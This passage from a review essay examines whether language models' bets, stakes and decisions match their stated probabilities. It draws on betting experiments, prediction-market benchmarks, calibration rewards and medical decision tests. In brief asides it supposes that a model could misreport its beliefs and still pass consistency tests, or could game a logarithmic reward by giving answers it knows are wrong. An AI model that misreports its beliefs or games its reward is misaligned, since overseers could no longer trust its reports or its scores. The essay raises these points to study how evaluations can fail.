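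The round can't fully explain why larger bets were right more often, though, because 98.8% of the largest bets were right and no run got more than 89.3% of its predictions right in any round. The bankrolls also allow a check within single rounds. In the first round of its first run, Qwen got 76.7% of its predictions right. Equal stakes would have left it with at most 1.53 million coins, but it ended the round with 2.0 million, so at least 97% of the coins it staked must have been on correct predictions. In its second run, Qwen staked one coin on each prediction in round one, then nearly doubled its money in round two with only 74.7% of its predictions right. But all three Grok runs ended the first round with about what equal stakes would have earned. Either Grok's larger bets were right no more often than its smaller ones, or they were right more often but Grok left some coins unstaked.

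Todasco's published tables don't break down the results by stake and round together, so they don't show how much of the overall pattern remains within a round. The log of each bet includes both, and Todasco deposited the data on the Open Science Framework, so a reanalysis could answer the question.

The stakes may also simply reflect which answering models are strong. Four of the six got between 90% and 97% of the questions right, while the other two got 22% and 38%. A predictor that always bet on the strong four and against the weak two would have been right 86.2% of the time, more often than the predictors that actually placed bets. If it also staked more on its bets about the strong models, its large bets would have been right 94% of the time and its small ones 70%.

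Even 98.8% doesn't require much insight into individual questions. The three best models got 99% of the questions with a numerical answer right, so a predictor could do about as well by betting heavily whenever one of those three answered such a question. It is reasonable to bet on a model's overall strength, but an evaluator who hopes that small stakes will flag individual doubtful answers needs the stakes to also reflect differences between one model's answers.

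The models also don't seem to have done exactly what Todasco asked. A risk-neutral agent told to maximize its balance would stake about 100,000 coins in round one on each of the ten predictions it was most sure of, and 1 coin on each of the other 140. With the models' bankrolls, this strategy would have produced roughly 850 bets near the maximum over the nine runs. The models made only 170 bets of 40,000 coins or more, and 81% of their bets were between 1,001 and 40,000. A model that followed the instruction exactly would have used only two stake sizes, so the smooth rise in accuracy exists only because the models were more cautious than the instruction implied.

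### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Sun and colleagues found that five models were right more often when they stated higher confidence, but were still far too confident overall. Even when the three best models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were wrong 14% to 20% of the time. When GPT-4o and o1 lowered their confidence by 10 points, their accuracy fell by about 25 points, so they were most overconfident when they expressed some doubt. People who answered a sample of the same questions expected to be right 70% of the time and were right 66% of the time.

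Calling a number a bet doesn't make it better calibrated. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately wrote a "confidence bet" between 0 and 100 that it would win, and the prompt told it to think of the number as dollars. The bets had no payoff rule, so they were really stated probabilities.

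Debates are a convenient test of calibration because no one has to judge who won. Exactly one side wins, so the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with estimates of 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves, the average rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling them that their chance was exactly 50% lowered the opening average to 50.0%, but it still rose to 57.1% by the end.

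Token probabilities did better than stated confidence in a study of financial news. Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2026), in *Out of the Black Box*, had GPT-4o classify 100,000 news items as good or bad for a company's share price, and measured its confidence from the probabilities of the two answers. The classifications matched the share's movement that day for 64.7% of items in the highest-confidence fifth and 51%, barely above chance, in the lowest.

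They then simulated a portfolio that bought shares after good overnight news and bet against shares after bad news. Its Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by how much the returns vary, was 4.24. Keeping only the predictions with high token probabilities raised it to 5.15. Keeping only those with high stated confidence did not increase the return, and it lowered the Sharpe ratio. The two measures ranked the news items fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.74, so the difference in results must come from the items they ranked differently.

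A model's answer can bias its stated confidence, because the model writes the answer first. Chen and colleagues ran the same prompt several times on each news item, and the classification sometimes changed by chance. For the same item, stated confidence was 0.034 higher on average when the model had written "A" for positive than when it had written "B" for negative. A similar bias could affect Todasco's stakes, because the predictors wrote each stake after answering yes or no.

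Stated confidence isn't always the worse measure. *DirEAG* (2026) cites earlier work which found that, in models trained on human feedback, stated confidence can be better calibrated than token probabilities. This needn't conflict with the portfolio result, because calibration is about whether the numbers match how often the models are right, while the portfolios required only a good ranking of the predictions.

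### Bets against a market price

All of Todasco's bets had even odds, so a larger stake could just mean more confidence. In a prediction market, where people trade tickets that pay $1 if an event happens, each ticket has its own price. A Kelly bettor stakes more when its belief is further from that price. But the price already combines what many traders know, so a bettor who strongly disagrees with it is often wrong.

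*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast 1,367 real events, three quarters of them in sport. Every model received the same news and current market prices. The models gave only probabilities, and a formula then bet $1 in every market on the side with the higher expected return according to the model's forecast.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Returned per $1 staked |
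|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Calibration error is the average gap between a forecast and how often events with that forecast happened. Lower is better for both. All five models were better calibrated than the market, but none broke even. Only GPT-5 had a better Brier score than the market, and the margin was too small to mean much. A forecaster that repeated the market's probabilities would have lost 10 cents per dollar, so part of the loss probably comes from trading costs and from having to bet on everything.

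The models rank differently from column to column because each column measures something different, and none measures plain accuracy. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a 60% chance. A forecaster who says 60% and one who says 100% both predict "yes" and are right equally often, but their expected Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.40.

Calibration doesn't measure how informative forecasts are. Suppose the home side wins half the matches in a league. Someone who says 50% before every match is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.25, but their forecasts don't help predict which matches the home side will win. Someone who says 90% before every home win and 10% before every other match has a calibration error of 0.1 but a better Brier score of 0.01.

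Profit also depends on the price. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event with a 60% chance happens. A forecaster who says 90% is further from the truth than the market's 50%, but still earns 10 cents on average by buying the ticket.

A forecaster who is more accurate than the market can also lose money by dividing it badly. In another of their examples, the market prices three outcomes at 80, 10 and 10 cents, a forecaster puts them at 64%, 32% and 4%, and their true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. By squared distance, the forecast is slightly closer to the true chances than the prices are. But a Kelly bettor who trusts the forecast splits each dollar into bets of 64, 32 and 4 cents, and gets back 72 cents on average.

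The remedy Gu and colleagues propose is to buy tickets in proportion to the gap between forecast and price. Let *p* be the forecast, *q* the price and *o* the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Buying 2(*p* − *q*) tickets, or "no" tickets if that number is negative, earns

2(*p* − *q*)(*o* − *q*) = [(*o* − *q*)² − (*o* − *p*)²] + (*p* − *q*)².

The term in square brackets is how much lower the forecast's squared error is than the market's. The last term depends only on how much the two disagree and is never negative. So, before trading costs, a forecaster with a better Brier score than the market makes money over a series of such bets, and one with a slightly worse score can still make money if it disagrees enough with the market.

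They simulated this on 94,453 forecasts by 18 recent models, assuming that the bets don't move the prices. Gemini 3.1 Pro returned 38.9%, of which 11.7 points came from being more accurate than the market and 27.2 from disagreeing with it. With one prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 15.4 points because it was less accurate than the market but gained 32.2 from disagreeing with it, for a return of 16.8%. Several weaker models lost money. Kelly stakes did badly because they are very sensitive to errors in the probabilities.

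With this formula, a model bets more when the gap between its estimate and the market price is larger, but the models were not right more often when the gap was larger. Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimates were rarely far from the market price, won roughly the same share of bets at gaps of up to 50 points. For a larger group that included GPT-5.2, the share fell from over 50% to under 30% as the gap grew.

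When the model's probability differed from the market's by more than 50 percentage points, most bets lost. Gu and colleagues sort these bets into nine categories by type of model and size of gap, and the share won ranges from 3% to 34%. Five of the nine categories still made a profit because the winning tickets were cheap. In late January 2026, for example, the market price implied a 98% chance of more than two inches of rain in Dallas that month, while Gemini 3 estimated 22%. The model cited the low rainfall so far and the fact that market prices implied a higher chance of three inches than of two, which is impossible. A "no" ticket cost 5 cents and paid $1. Some categories contain very few bets, so one or two wins like this can determine a category's whole return.

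Gu and colleagues also gave a Gemini 3 agent $200 of real money to trade with for 26 days. It ended with $360.67, a return of 80%, although it won only about half its trades. Without the three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%.

A formula set the stakes in all of these tests, so the profits reflect the quality of the models' probabilities, not their skill at sizing bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) reports a preliminary result in which better rules for selecting and sizing bets improved returns even though the forecasts stayed the same. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), models manage their own portfolios with real capital. Their returns depend on how well they size and time bets as well as on the quality of their forecasts, so the returns are a poor measure of belief.

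### Payoff rules in prompts and in training

When a model is told the penalty for mistakes in advance, each question becomes a bet of fixed size that it can decline. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating such a penalty in the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a decision threshold stated in the prompt. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A mistake loses 3 points at a threshold of 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points at 90%.

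Most benchmarks contain no such bet. Nine of the ten that Kalai and colleagues examined mark answers only as right or wrong, so a guess never scores less than "I don't know". A model tuned to do well on these benchmarks has probably learned to guess.

Announcing a penalty may not be enough to undo this habit. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports an experiment that varied the penalty stated in the prompt. Models kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty for a mistake was far larger than the reward for a correct answer. They may have misjudged their chances of being right, ignored the penalty, or failed to work out how confident they needed to be for answering to be worthwhile.

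*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) sets out prompts that could help separate these explanations. One gives a threshold of 75% and a penalty of 3 points for a mistake. Another gives the same threshold but awards 0.75 points for "I don't know" and nothing for a mistake, so answering becomes worthwhile at the same probability. Others give only the points and leave the model to work out the threshold. If a model declines the right questions only when the prompt names the threshold, it is following an instruction rather than weighing a bet.

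Reward in reinforcement learning changes the model itself, making high-reward kinds of answer more likely in future, whereas points announced in a prompt do not. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same scoring rule for testing and training. With a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and declining earns nothing. This is equivalent to paying 85 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the answer is right. On average, answering scores better than declining only when the model's chance of being right is above 85%, but the model still has to learn what that chance is.

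Other methods train the stated probability directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains one called RLCR, which Mehul Damani and colleagues developed. The model writes an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty of (1 − *q*)² if correct or *q*² if wrong. This penalty is the quadratic scoring rule, so if the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the model gets the highest average reward by stating *q* = *p*. That average is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², which grows with *p*, so the model also does best to give the answer most likely to be right.

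The logarithmic rule would undermine this. A model with a 30% chance of being right would average a reward of about −0.31 if it gave an honest answer and probability, but it could get 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating a probability of zero. According to *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026), Damani and colleagues proved their method rewards both accuracy and calibration for a particular class of proper scoring rules.

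*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same quadratic penalty and also uses the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning. Some other recent rewards are not proper, so they don't necessarily favour honesty. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives two examples, one of which penalizes the absolute gap between the model's confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy.

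The gains in calibration can be fairly small. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that spreads probability over a set of options. Its reward for choosing an option is 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it isn't, minus the probability it gave that option. On average, this reward pushes the model in the same direction as the quadratic rule. In three training runs with this reward, the calibration error was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for ordinary training on the correct answers. Accuracy was about 72% either way. On tasks that differed somewhat from the training tasks, the calibration error was 0.129 with the reward and 0.149 without it, so even with the reward, the model's probabilities were off by about 13 percentage points on average.

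## Do stated probabilities predict what models bet and do?

A model can state well-calibrated probabilities but not act on them when it places a bet, decides whether to look something up or diagnoses a patient. Researchers test for this by comparing the model's stated probability with its action on the same question. The three main studies reach rather different conclusions.

### Bets that contradict beliefs

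Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, the strongest of which were GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first checked that the models could work out a sensible bet on a fair coin. The prompt gave a market price of 0.25 or 0.75 for heads, $100 of capital and a utility function to maximize. The best bet on the cheaper side is all $100 with linear utility and $33 with logarithmic utility.

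GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash got all four versions exactly right. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small always chose the right side but missed the logarithmic amount by $8 to $21. Llama 3.1 8B also chose the right side but missed by $33 to $50. Only Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side, twice in four tries, and one of those times it bet the whole $100.

The best models managed this even though one of the two worked examples in the logarithmic prompt is wrong. In that example, a bettor who thinks "Yes" has a 15% chance when the market has it at 25% stakes $13.30 on "No". The right stake is $40, because "No" costs 75 cents and the bettor gives it an 85% chance: (0.85 − 0.75)/(1 − 0.75) = 0.4.

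The main experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a website where people publish forecasts. All opened after the models' training data ended, and each had at least 100 forecasters, whose combined probability served as the market price. One question was whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027, with "Yes" priced at 45.4 cents.

Pal and colleagues measured each model's belief in two ways. They asked the model to state a probability after some analysis, and they made it answer with a single letter, T or F, and read the token probabilities. Then they showed the model the price and had it bet up to $100 on either side.

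They measured how far each bet was, in dollars, from the best bet for the model's belief, counting bets on "No" as negative. A bet of $30 on "Yes" is therefore $50 away from a bet of $20 on "No". They also calculated this distance for two simple strategies, never betting and betting as if every event had a 50% chance. Under logarithmic utility, most models were further from their own best bets than either strategy was.

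A model has to make a fairly serious mistake to do worse than not betting. If its belief calls for $20 on "Yes", not betting is off by $20. A bet is off by more than that only if it is on "No" or is more than $40 on "Yes".

Many of the bets were on the wrong side, meaning "No" when the model's belief was above the price or "Yes" when it was below. Bets were on the right side at most 79% of the time for any combination of model, belief measure and utility function, and the GPT models bet against their own beliefs more often than not. The bets weren't random, though, and each model's choices of side under linear and logarithmic utility were about 90% correlated.

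### Did the models learn from the price?

The models may have changed their minds for a good reason. They stated their beliefs before they saw the price, which is useful evidence because it combines the forecasts of 100 people. The betting prompt also told them to form their own estimate when they could already see the price.

But a model that moves only part of the way towards the price should still bet on the same side. Let *p* be its original belief, *q* the price and *w* the fraction of the distance it moves. Its new belief is *p* + *w*(*q* − *p*), which differs from the price by (1 − *w*)(*p* − *q*). If *w* is less than 1, this difference has the same sign as *p* − *q*, and the Kelly stake is also multiplied by 1 − *w*. At a price of 0.454, a model with a belief of 0.70 should bet $45 on "Yes". If it moves halfway, to 0.577, it should bet $22.50, and if it adopts the price, it should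 bet nothing. All of these bets are at least as close to $45 as a bet of zero, so this kind of learning also can't explain why models did worse than not betting.

To switch sides, a model has to move its estimate past the price. That can be rational if the crowd's evidence is independent of the model's. Suppose the model starts at even odds, its own evidence raises its estimate to 70%, and separate evidence has raised the crowd's to 80%. Multiplying the odds gives 7/3 × 4 = 28/3, or about 90%. The model should now bet on "Yes" at 80 cents, although at 70% it would have bet on "No". But 100 forecasters have probably seen most of what the model knows, so cases like this should be rare.

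Some duller explanations seem more likely:

- **Chance.** A model's estimates vary from one run to the next, so a new estimate can land on the other side of the price, especially if the first one was close to it. Pal and colleagues give one match rate for all the questions, which doesn't show whether the mismatches cluster near the price.
- **The example in the prompt.** The Metaculus prompt had a single worked example, a bet on "Yes", which may have pulled bets in that direction. A constant pull towards "Yes" would also make a model's bets agree across the two utility functions.
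- **Betting on what will happen.** If a model gives an event a 90% chance and the price is 93 cents, the profitable side is "No". A model that just backs the likelier outcome will get this wrong.
- **Extra reasoning.** The one-letter answers left no room for reasoning, but the bets did, so the model may have thought better of its first answer.

Pal and colleagues compare each model's bets only with the beliefs it stated earlier. If they also recorded the model's estimate while it was betting, they could tell whether it had changed its belief or failed to act on it.

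### Searching for answers and standing firm

Few people ask a model to bet for them, so Pal and colleagues also tested two situations that come up more often. In one, each model answered 400 trivia questions and gave its confidence. In a separate conversation, it got the same questions and a search tool that would reliably give the correct answer, and was told to use the tool only if it was unsure.

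The threshold for "unsure" may reasonably vary between models, so the researchers checked only whether models searched less often as their confidence rose. They sorted the questions into ten groups by confidence and took the rank correlation between a group's confidence and how often the model answered without searching. The correlation is 1 if that rate rises at every step up in confidence and −1 if it falls at every step. It was moderately positive for most models, but about zero for Mistral when measured with stated confidence and for Llama when measured with token probabilities.

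These scores don't measure how much the search rate changes between groups. A model whose search rate falls from 52% to 43%, one point per group, scores 1, and so does a model whose rate falls from 100% to 0%. With only about 40 questions in a group, chance can easily reorder groups with similar rates. A score near zero may therefore come from a model that searches at about the same rate whatever its confidence.

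In the other test, the model answered a question and the user then told it the answer was wrong. A consistent model should stick to its confident answers more often than to its doubtful ones. Pal and colleagues scored this consistency in the same way, using questions about code, facts, science and maths. When they measured confidence from token probabilities, average scores ranged from 0.04 for Llama to 0.88 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model than GPT-4o mini, scored only 0.44.

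The scores depend heavily on how the researchers measured confidence. For the three open models, they also drew 100 answers to each question and counted how many agreed with the main answer. On one set of factual questions, the same behaviour by Llama scored −0.89 with token probabilities, which looks almost perfectly perverse, and 0.64 with sampling, which looks fairly sensible. Across all three open models, the average was 0.41 with token probabilities and 0.61 with sampling.

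Asking the open models to end their first answer with a percentage confidence also raised the sampling-based score, by 0.19 on average. Telling them to stick to beliefs they were confident in raised it by 0.12.

Better-calibrated models were not reliably more consistent. Pal and colleagues correlated the models' ranks for calibration with their ranks for consistency in each experiment. The correlations ranged from −0.46 to 0.69 and averaged 0.17, compared with 0.51 for task performance. Seven models are too few to say much, since a rank correlation among seven has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. A weak link wouldn't be surprising, because calibration doesn't depend on what a model does with its probabilities.

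Pal and colleagues suggest two causes and think both probably contribute. The methods for measuring belief may be faulty, and the models may have no settled beliefs to guide their actions.

### Do decisions contain information that the stated probability lacks?

Yamin and colleagues ask whether the probability a model states could be the belief it acts on, and they assume nothing about what the model wants. They first posted the paper in February 2026 as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* and later retitled it and added new tests and results.

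Their main test is for sufficiency. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of being ill, and 30 of them are. In separate conversations, the model diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill. If 30% sums up everything the model knows about each patient, the 40 should be no more likely to be ill than the rest, so about 12 of them should be ill. If instead 20 of the 40 are ill, and only 10 of the other 60, the decisions reflect information that the stated probability leaves out.

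The model's values can't explain such a result. Giving more weight to missed illnesses would make a model diagnose more patients, and giving more weight to false alarms would make it diagnose fewer, but neither would help it pick out the ill patients from a group it can't tell apart. Risk aversion wouldn't help it do so either, because it changes only how the model acts on the information it has.

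Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four medical tasks. Two used real data, on structural heart disease and diabetes. The other two, on fever and crying in young children, used statistical models that a paediatric expert had built. For each task they took 200 patient descriptions and repeated every question five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

A statistical test found that the actions carried information about who was ill beyond the stated probability in all 16 combinations of model and task. To measure how much, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error of the prediction.

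| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |
| Average | 16.3% | 5.2% | 2.1% | 7.7% | |

A negative number means that adding the action made the predictions slightly worse. The 95% confidence interval is above zero in only eight of the 16 cases, including all four for heart disease. The average for diabetes comes almost entirely from Llama. For the other three models, the stated probability usually contained most of the information in the action, with heart disease as the clear exception.

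Recalibrating the stated probabilities didn't remove the extra information. Recalibration replaces every 30% with the same new number, so it can't separate patients who had the same stated probability.

Random variation may account for part of the gap. When the researchers repeated a question about the same patient, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Suppose a model's answers for a patient average 40%, but it says 30% in one conversation. Its decision in another conversation may reflect the 40%. The decision then contains information that the stated probability lacks, even though both come from the same belief.

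The second test is for monotonicity, meaning that decisions should shift in one direction as the stated probability rises. With two possible actions, a model should diagnose illness at least as often at 60% as at 40%. Deferral adds a third action, and the researchers don't know how the model values it. They therefore sort patients into five groups by stated probability and check whether any scores for the three actions, from 0 to 1, make the average score rise from each group to the next. Their statistic is the smallest of these rises, under the scores that maximise it.

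The smallest rise was clearly positive in nine of the 16 cases and compatible with zero in six. In the remaining case, Llama on the fever task, it was clearly negative but small, at −0.011. Averages by model ranged from 0.052 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to 0.112 for DeepSeek-R1. Averages by task varied more, from 0.010 for diabetes to 0.118 for crying.

Neither test is much use alone. For example, an agent that states random probabilities and acts at random passes the sufficiency test, because its actions contain no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent that passes both tests is indistinguishable from some agent that holds the stated beliefs and acts on them, perhaps with some randomness. But a model that deliberately misreported its beliefs might still pass both tests.

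Stated probabilities can also guide decisions without being consistent with one another. A patient's probability of being ill should equal the average of the probabilities for each age group, weighted by how likely the patient is to belong to that group. Yamin and colleagues tested whether language models' probabilities followed this rule for several patient attributes. The language models typically violated it by much more than a simple statistical model did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

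### One belief behind sixteen answers

If any single answer is a noisy sign of what a model believes, it is better to combine several. Smolin and Wilder, the second of whom also worked on the medical study, did this in September 2026 with nine models ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. They used 500 cases in each of three domains:

- deciding whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease
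- judging whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf
- forecasting which version of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result

Each case had 16 outputs. Three were about probability: a number, a choice among five verbal labels and a choice among five ranges. One was a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other 12 were decisions with explicit rules, grouped into four matched triplets.

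| Stated threshold | Bet | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Screen at 33.3% or above | Gain 2 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 2 times a false alarm |
| Screen at 20% or above | Gain 4 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 4 times a false alarm |
| Screen at 10% or above | Gain 9 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 9 times a false alarm |
| Screen at 5% or above | Gain 19 points or lose 1 | A missed case costs 19 times a false alarm |

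The three entries in each row should lead to the same decision. If the gain or cost ratio is *r*, the bet and the cost rule both break even at the stated threshold, a probability of 1/(*r* + 1).

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single latent belief *z*, a hidden number between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 outputs for a case. For each yes/no question *j*, they modelled the log-odds of a "yes" as

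*α<sub>j</sub>* + *β<sub>j</sub>* × log(*z*/(1 − *z*)),

where *β<sub>j</sub>* is positive, so a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to say "yes" or "no" where this expression is zero, and the value of *z* at that point is the decision threshold it actually uses. Nothing forces that threshold to match the one in the prompt. The stated probability sets the scale, because the fit requires it to equal *z* on average.

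They estimated these numbers from one set of cases and tested them on another. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference.

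For the best models, the predictions also stayed accurate for unfamiliar wordings and domains. A fit based only on thresholds and costs from two domains could predict bets in the third. This is stronger evidence of a common underlying belief than success on familiar questions, because the fit can't have been tuned to the quirks of each prompt.

An evaluator can measure such a belief without using all 16 outputs. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the latent belief's predictive power. Smolin and Wilder measured predictive power as improvement over guessing. For example, if all the other outputs order 92% of pairs correctly and the stated probability alone orders 88%, the share is (0.88 − 0.5)/(0.92 − 0.5), or about 90%. The share was lower for weak models, whose latent beliefs also predicted their actions less well.

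They also ran a version of the sufficiency test that used the latent belief instead of a stated probability. The most capable models' decisions contained little information about the outcome beyond the latent belief, under 5% by their measure. This version was somewhat easier to pass, though, because they had inferred the latent belief partly from the decisions.

### Does calling a decision a bet change it?

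The matched triplets can show whether the word "bet" changes a model's behaviour. Smolin and Wilder plotted the thresholds that three models used. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B often used a higher certainty threshold for accepting a bet than for making the equivalent decision when it was worded differently. GPT-5.6 Terra largely did not, and its thresholds were the closest to the instructed ones.

Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could make the higher threshold for bets rational. Loss aversion, or weighing losses more heavily than gains, could also raise the threshold. If a model counts each lost point double, a bet that gains 2 or loses 1 breaks even when 2*p* = 2(1 − *p*), at 50% instead of 33.3%. The version that describes both kinds of mistake as losses would keep its threshold at 33.3%, because doubling both losses doesn't change their ratio. A reluctance to gamble, perhaps from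 training, would produce a similar pattern. In any of these cases, a weaker model's refusal to bet is poor evidence that its belief is below the break-even probability.

### How both results can be true

Pal and colleagues found widespread contradictions between beliefs and bets, while Smolin and Wilder found that one belief explains most of what capable models do. The findings differ partly because the two papers measure consistency differently. Suppose a model puts three patients' chances of kidney disease at 40%, 60% and 80%, and is offered a bet on each that gains 2 if the patient has the disease and loses 1 otherwise. The bet is worth taking whenever the chance is above one in three, so a model that accepts only the third bet contradicts its stated beliefs in two of three decisions. But a latent belief with a threshold of 70% predicts all three decisions. Pal and colleagues' betting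 test penalizes a model for using the wrong threshold, whereas Smolin and Wilder's predictions allow any threshold that the model applies consistently.

Studies of abstention, in which a model may decline to answer, show the same contrast. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues measured models' confidence on 1,000 factual questions, then asked the same questions with an added option to abstain. Lower confidence predicted abstention in all four models they analysed, including GPT-4o, which did badly in Pal and colleagues' betting test. Stated confidence helped to predict abstention even after they controlled for token probabilities, although token probabilities were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reaches the conclusion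 in its title with a similar design.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether changing the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, would change how often it abstained. They measured the difference between its activity on questions where it was confident and questions where it was not. As the model answered new questions, they added this difference to raise its confidence or subtracted it to lower its confidence. The model abstained less when they raised its confidence and more when they lowered it. This is evidence that confidence causes the decision whether to abstain.

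*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* uses a much stricter test. When a correct answer gains 1 point and a mistake loses 10, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 10/11, or about 91%. On very hard questions with penalties of 10 or more, ten models made choices consistent with their own stated confidence between 12% and 62% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence to decide barely changed this.

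Some of those failures were near misses. Gemini 3 Flash made the right choice only 40% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 89%, just below the lowest threshold. Its confidence was on the wrong side of the threshold by an average of 8 percentage points, counting correct choices as zero, compared with 37 points for GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano usually answered despite stating an average confidence of 51%, which is hard to explain as imprecision. A simple program that applied the penalty rule to GPT-5-nano's stated confidence would have avoided nearly all of its losses, so the model failed to use confidence estimates that were useful.

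The standard of consistency is only one of several differences between the two betting studies.

| Difference | Pal and colleagues | Smolin and Wilder | Has anyone tested its effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Seven, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nine, up to GPT-5.6 Terra | Partly: stronger models were more coherent on the same tasks |
| Measure of belief | One stated probability or token probability | Inferred from several outputs | Yes: one stated probability is nearly as good in the best models |
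| Wording | Always a bet | A bet, a threshold or costs | Yes: the effect is large in weak models and small in the strongest |
| Market price | In the prompt | None | No |
| Form of the bet | Choose a side and an amount | Accept or decline | No |
| Standard | The side and size that the belief calls for | Predictable from one belief | Partly: the strongest model also came close to the instructed thresholds |

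The studies share no models, so improvements in models between the studies may explain much of the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o handled the coin toss perfectly, which suggests that arithmetic wasn't the main problem. But the coin's probability was obvious, whereas on Metaculus the models had to estimate one. Smolin and Wilder found that such estimates are unstable. In two of the models they tested, about half the variation in the stated probability for a case came from the reasoning the model happened to write first. The stated probability predicted decisions better when both followed the same reasoning, so comparing a belief and a bet from separate conversations makes a model look less consistent than it is within a single conversation.

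The effect of a market price is still the biggest gap in the evidence. A model that believes an event is 60% likely should bet on it if the price is below 60% and against it if the price is above, and it has to keep its own estimate separate from the price in the prompt. Running GPT-5.6 Terra on Pal and colleagues' questions, with and without the price, would show how much the price matters.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) hints at how recent models handle prices. Four models gave probabilities for each of the 104 matches and bet up to $100 in the same reply. They could look up the bookmakers' odds, and their probabilities closely followed those odds, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99.

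Grok's stakes had a correlation of 0.85 with its confidence in the chosen outcome but only 0.13 with its edge, the gap between its own probability and the market's. Ding and colleagues call this Kelly-like, which seems generous because a Kelly bettor with no edge stakes nothing, however confident it is. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, staked slightly more when it was less confident (a correlation of −0.20), because it put its larger stakes on outsiders it considered underpriced.

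The bookmakers' odds also included a margin of about 5%, so a bettor who agreed with the market would expect to lose nearly 5 cents on every dollar bet. Grok still bet on all 104 matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 103, Claude on 73 and GPT-5.5 on 55. Ding and colleagues don't report how often the models bet on outcomes that their own probabilities implied would be profitable on average, but they have released the probabilities, bets and odds needed to calculate it.

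## Are models' budget allocations consistent enough to reveal preferences?

Economists check whether an agent's budget allocations are consistent with each other, because no event can show that an allocation was wrong. They have the agent spend a budget at many different prices and ask whether any single set of preferences could explain everything it bought.

### Two purchases that contradict each other

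Suppose an agent has $100 to spend on two goods. When the first costs $1 a unit and the second costs $2, it buys 20 units of the first and 40 of the second. When the prices are reversed, it buys 40 units of the first and 20 of the second. It spends the whole $100 each time.

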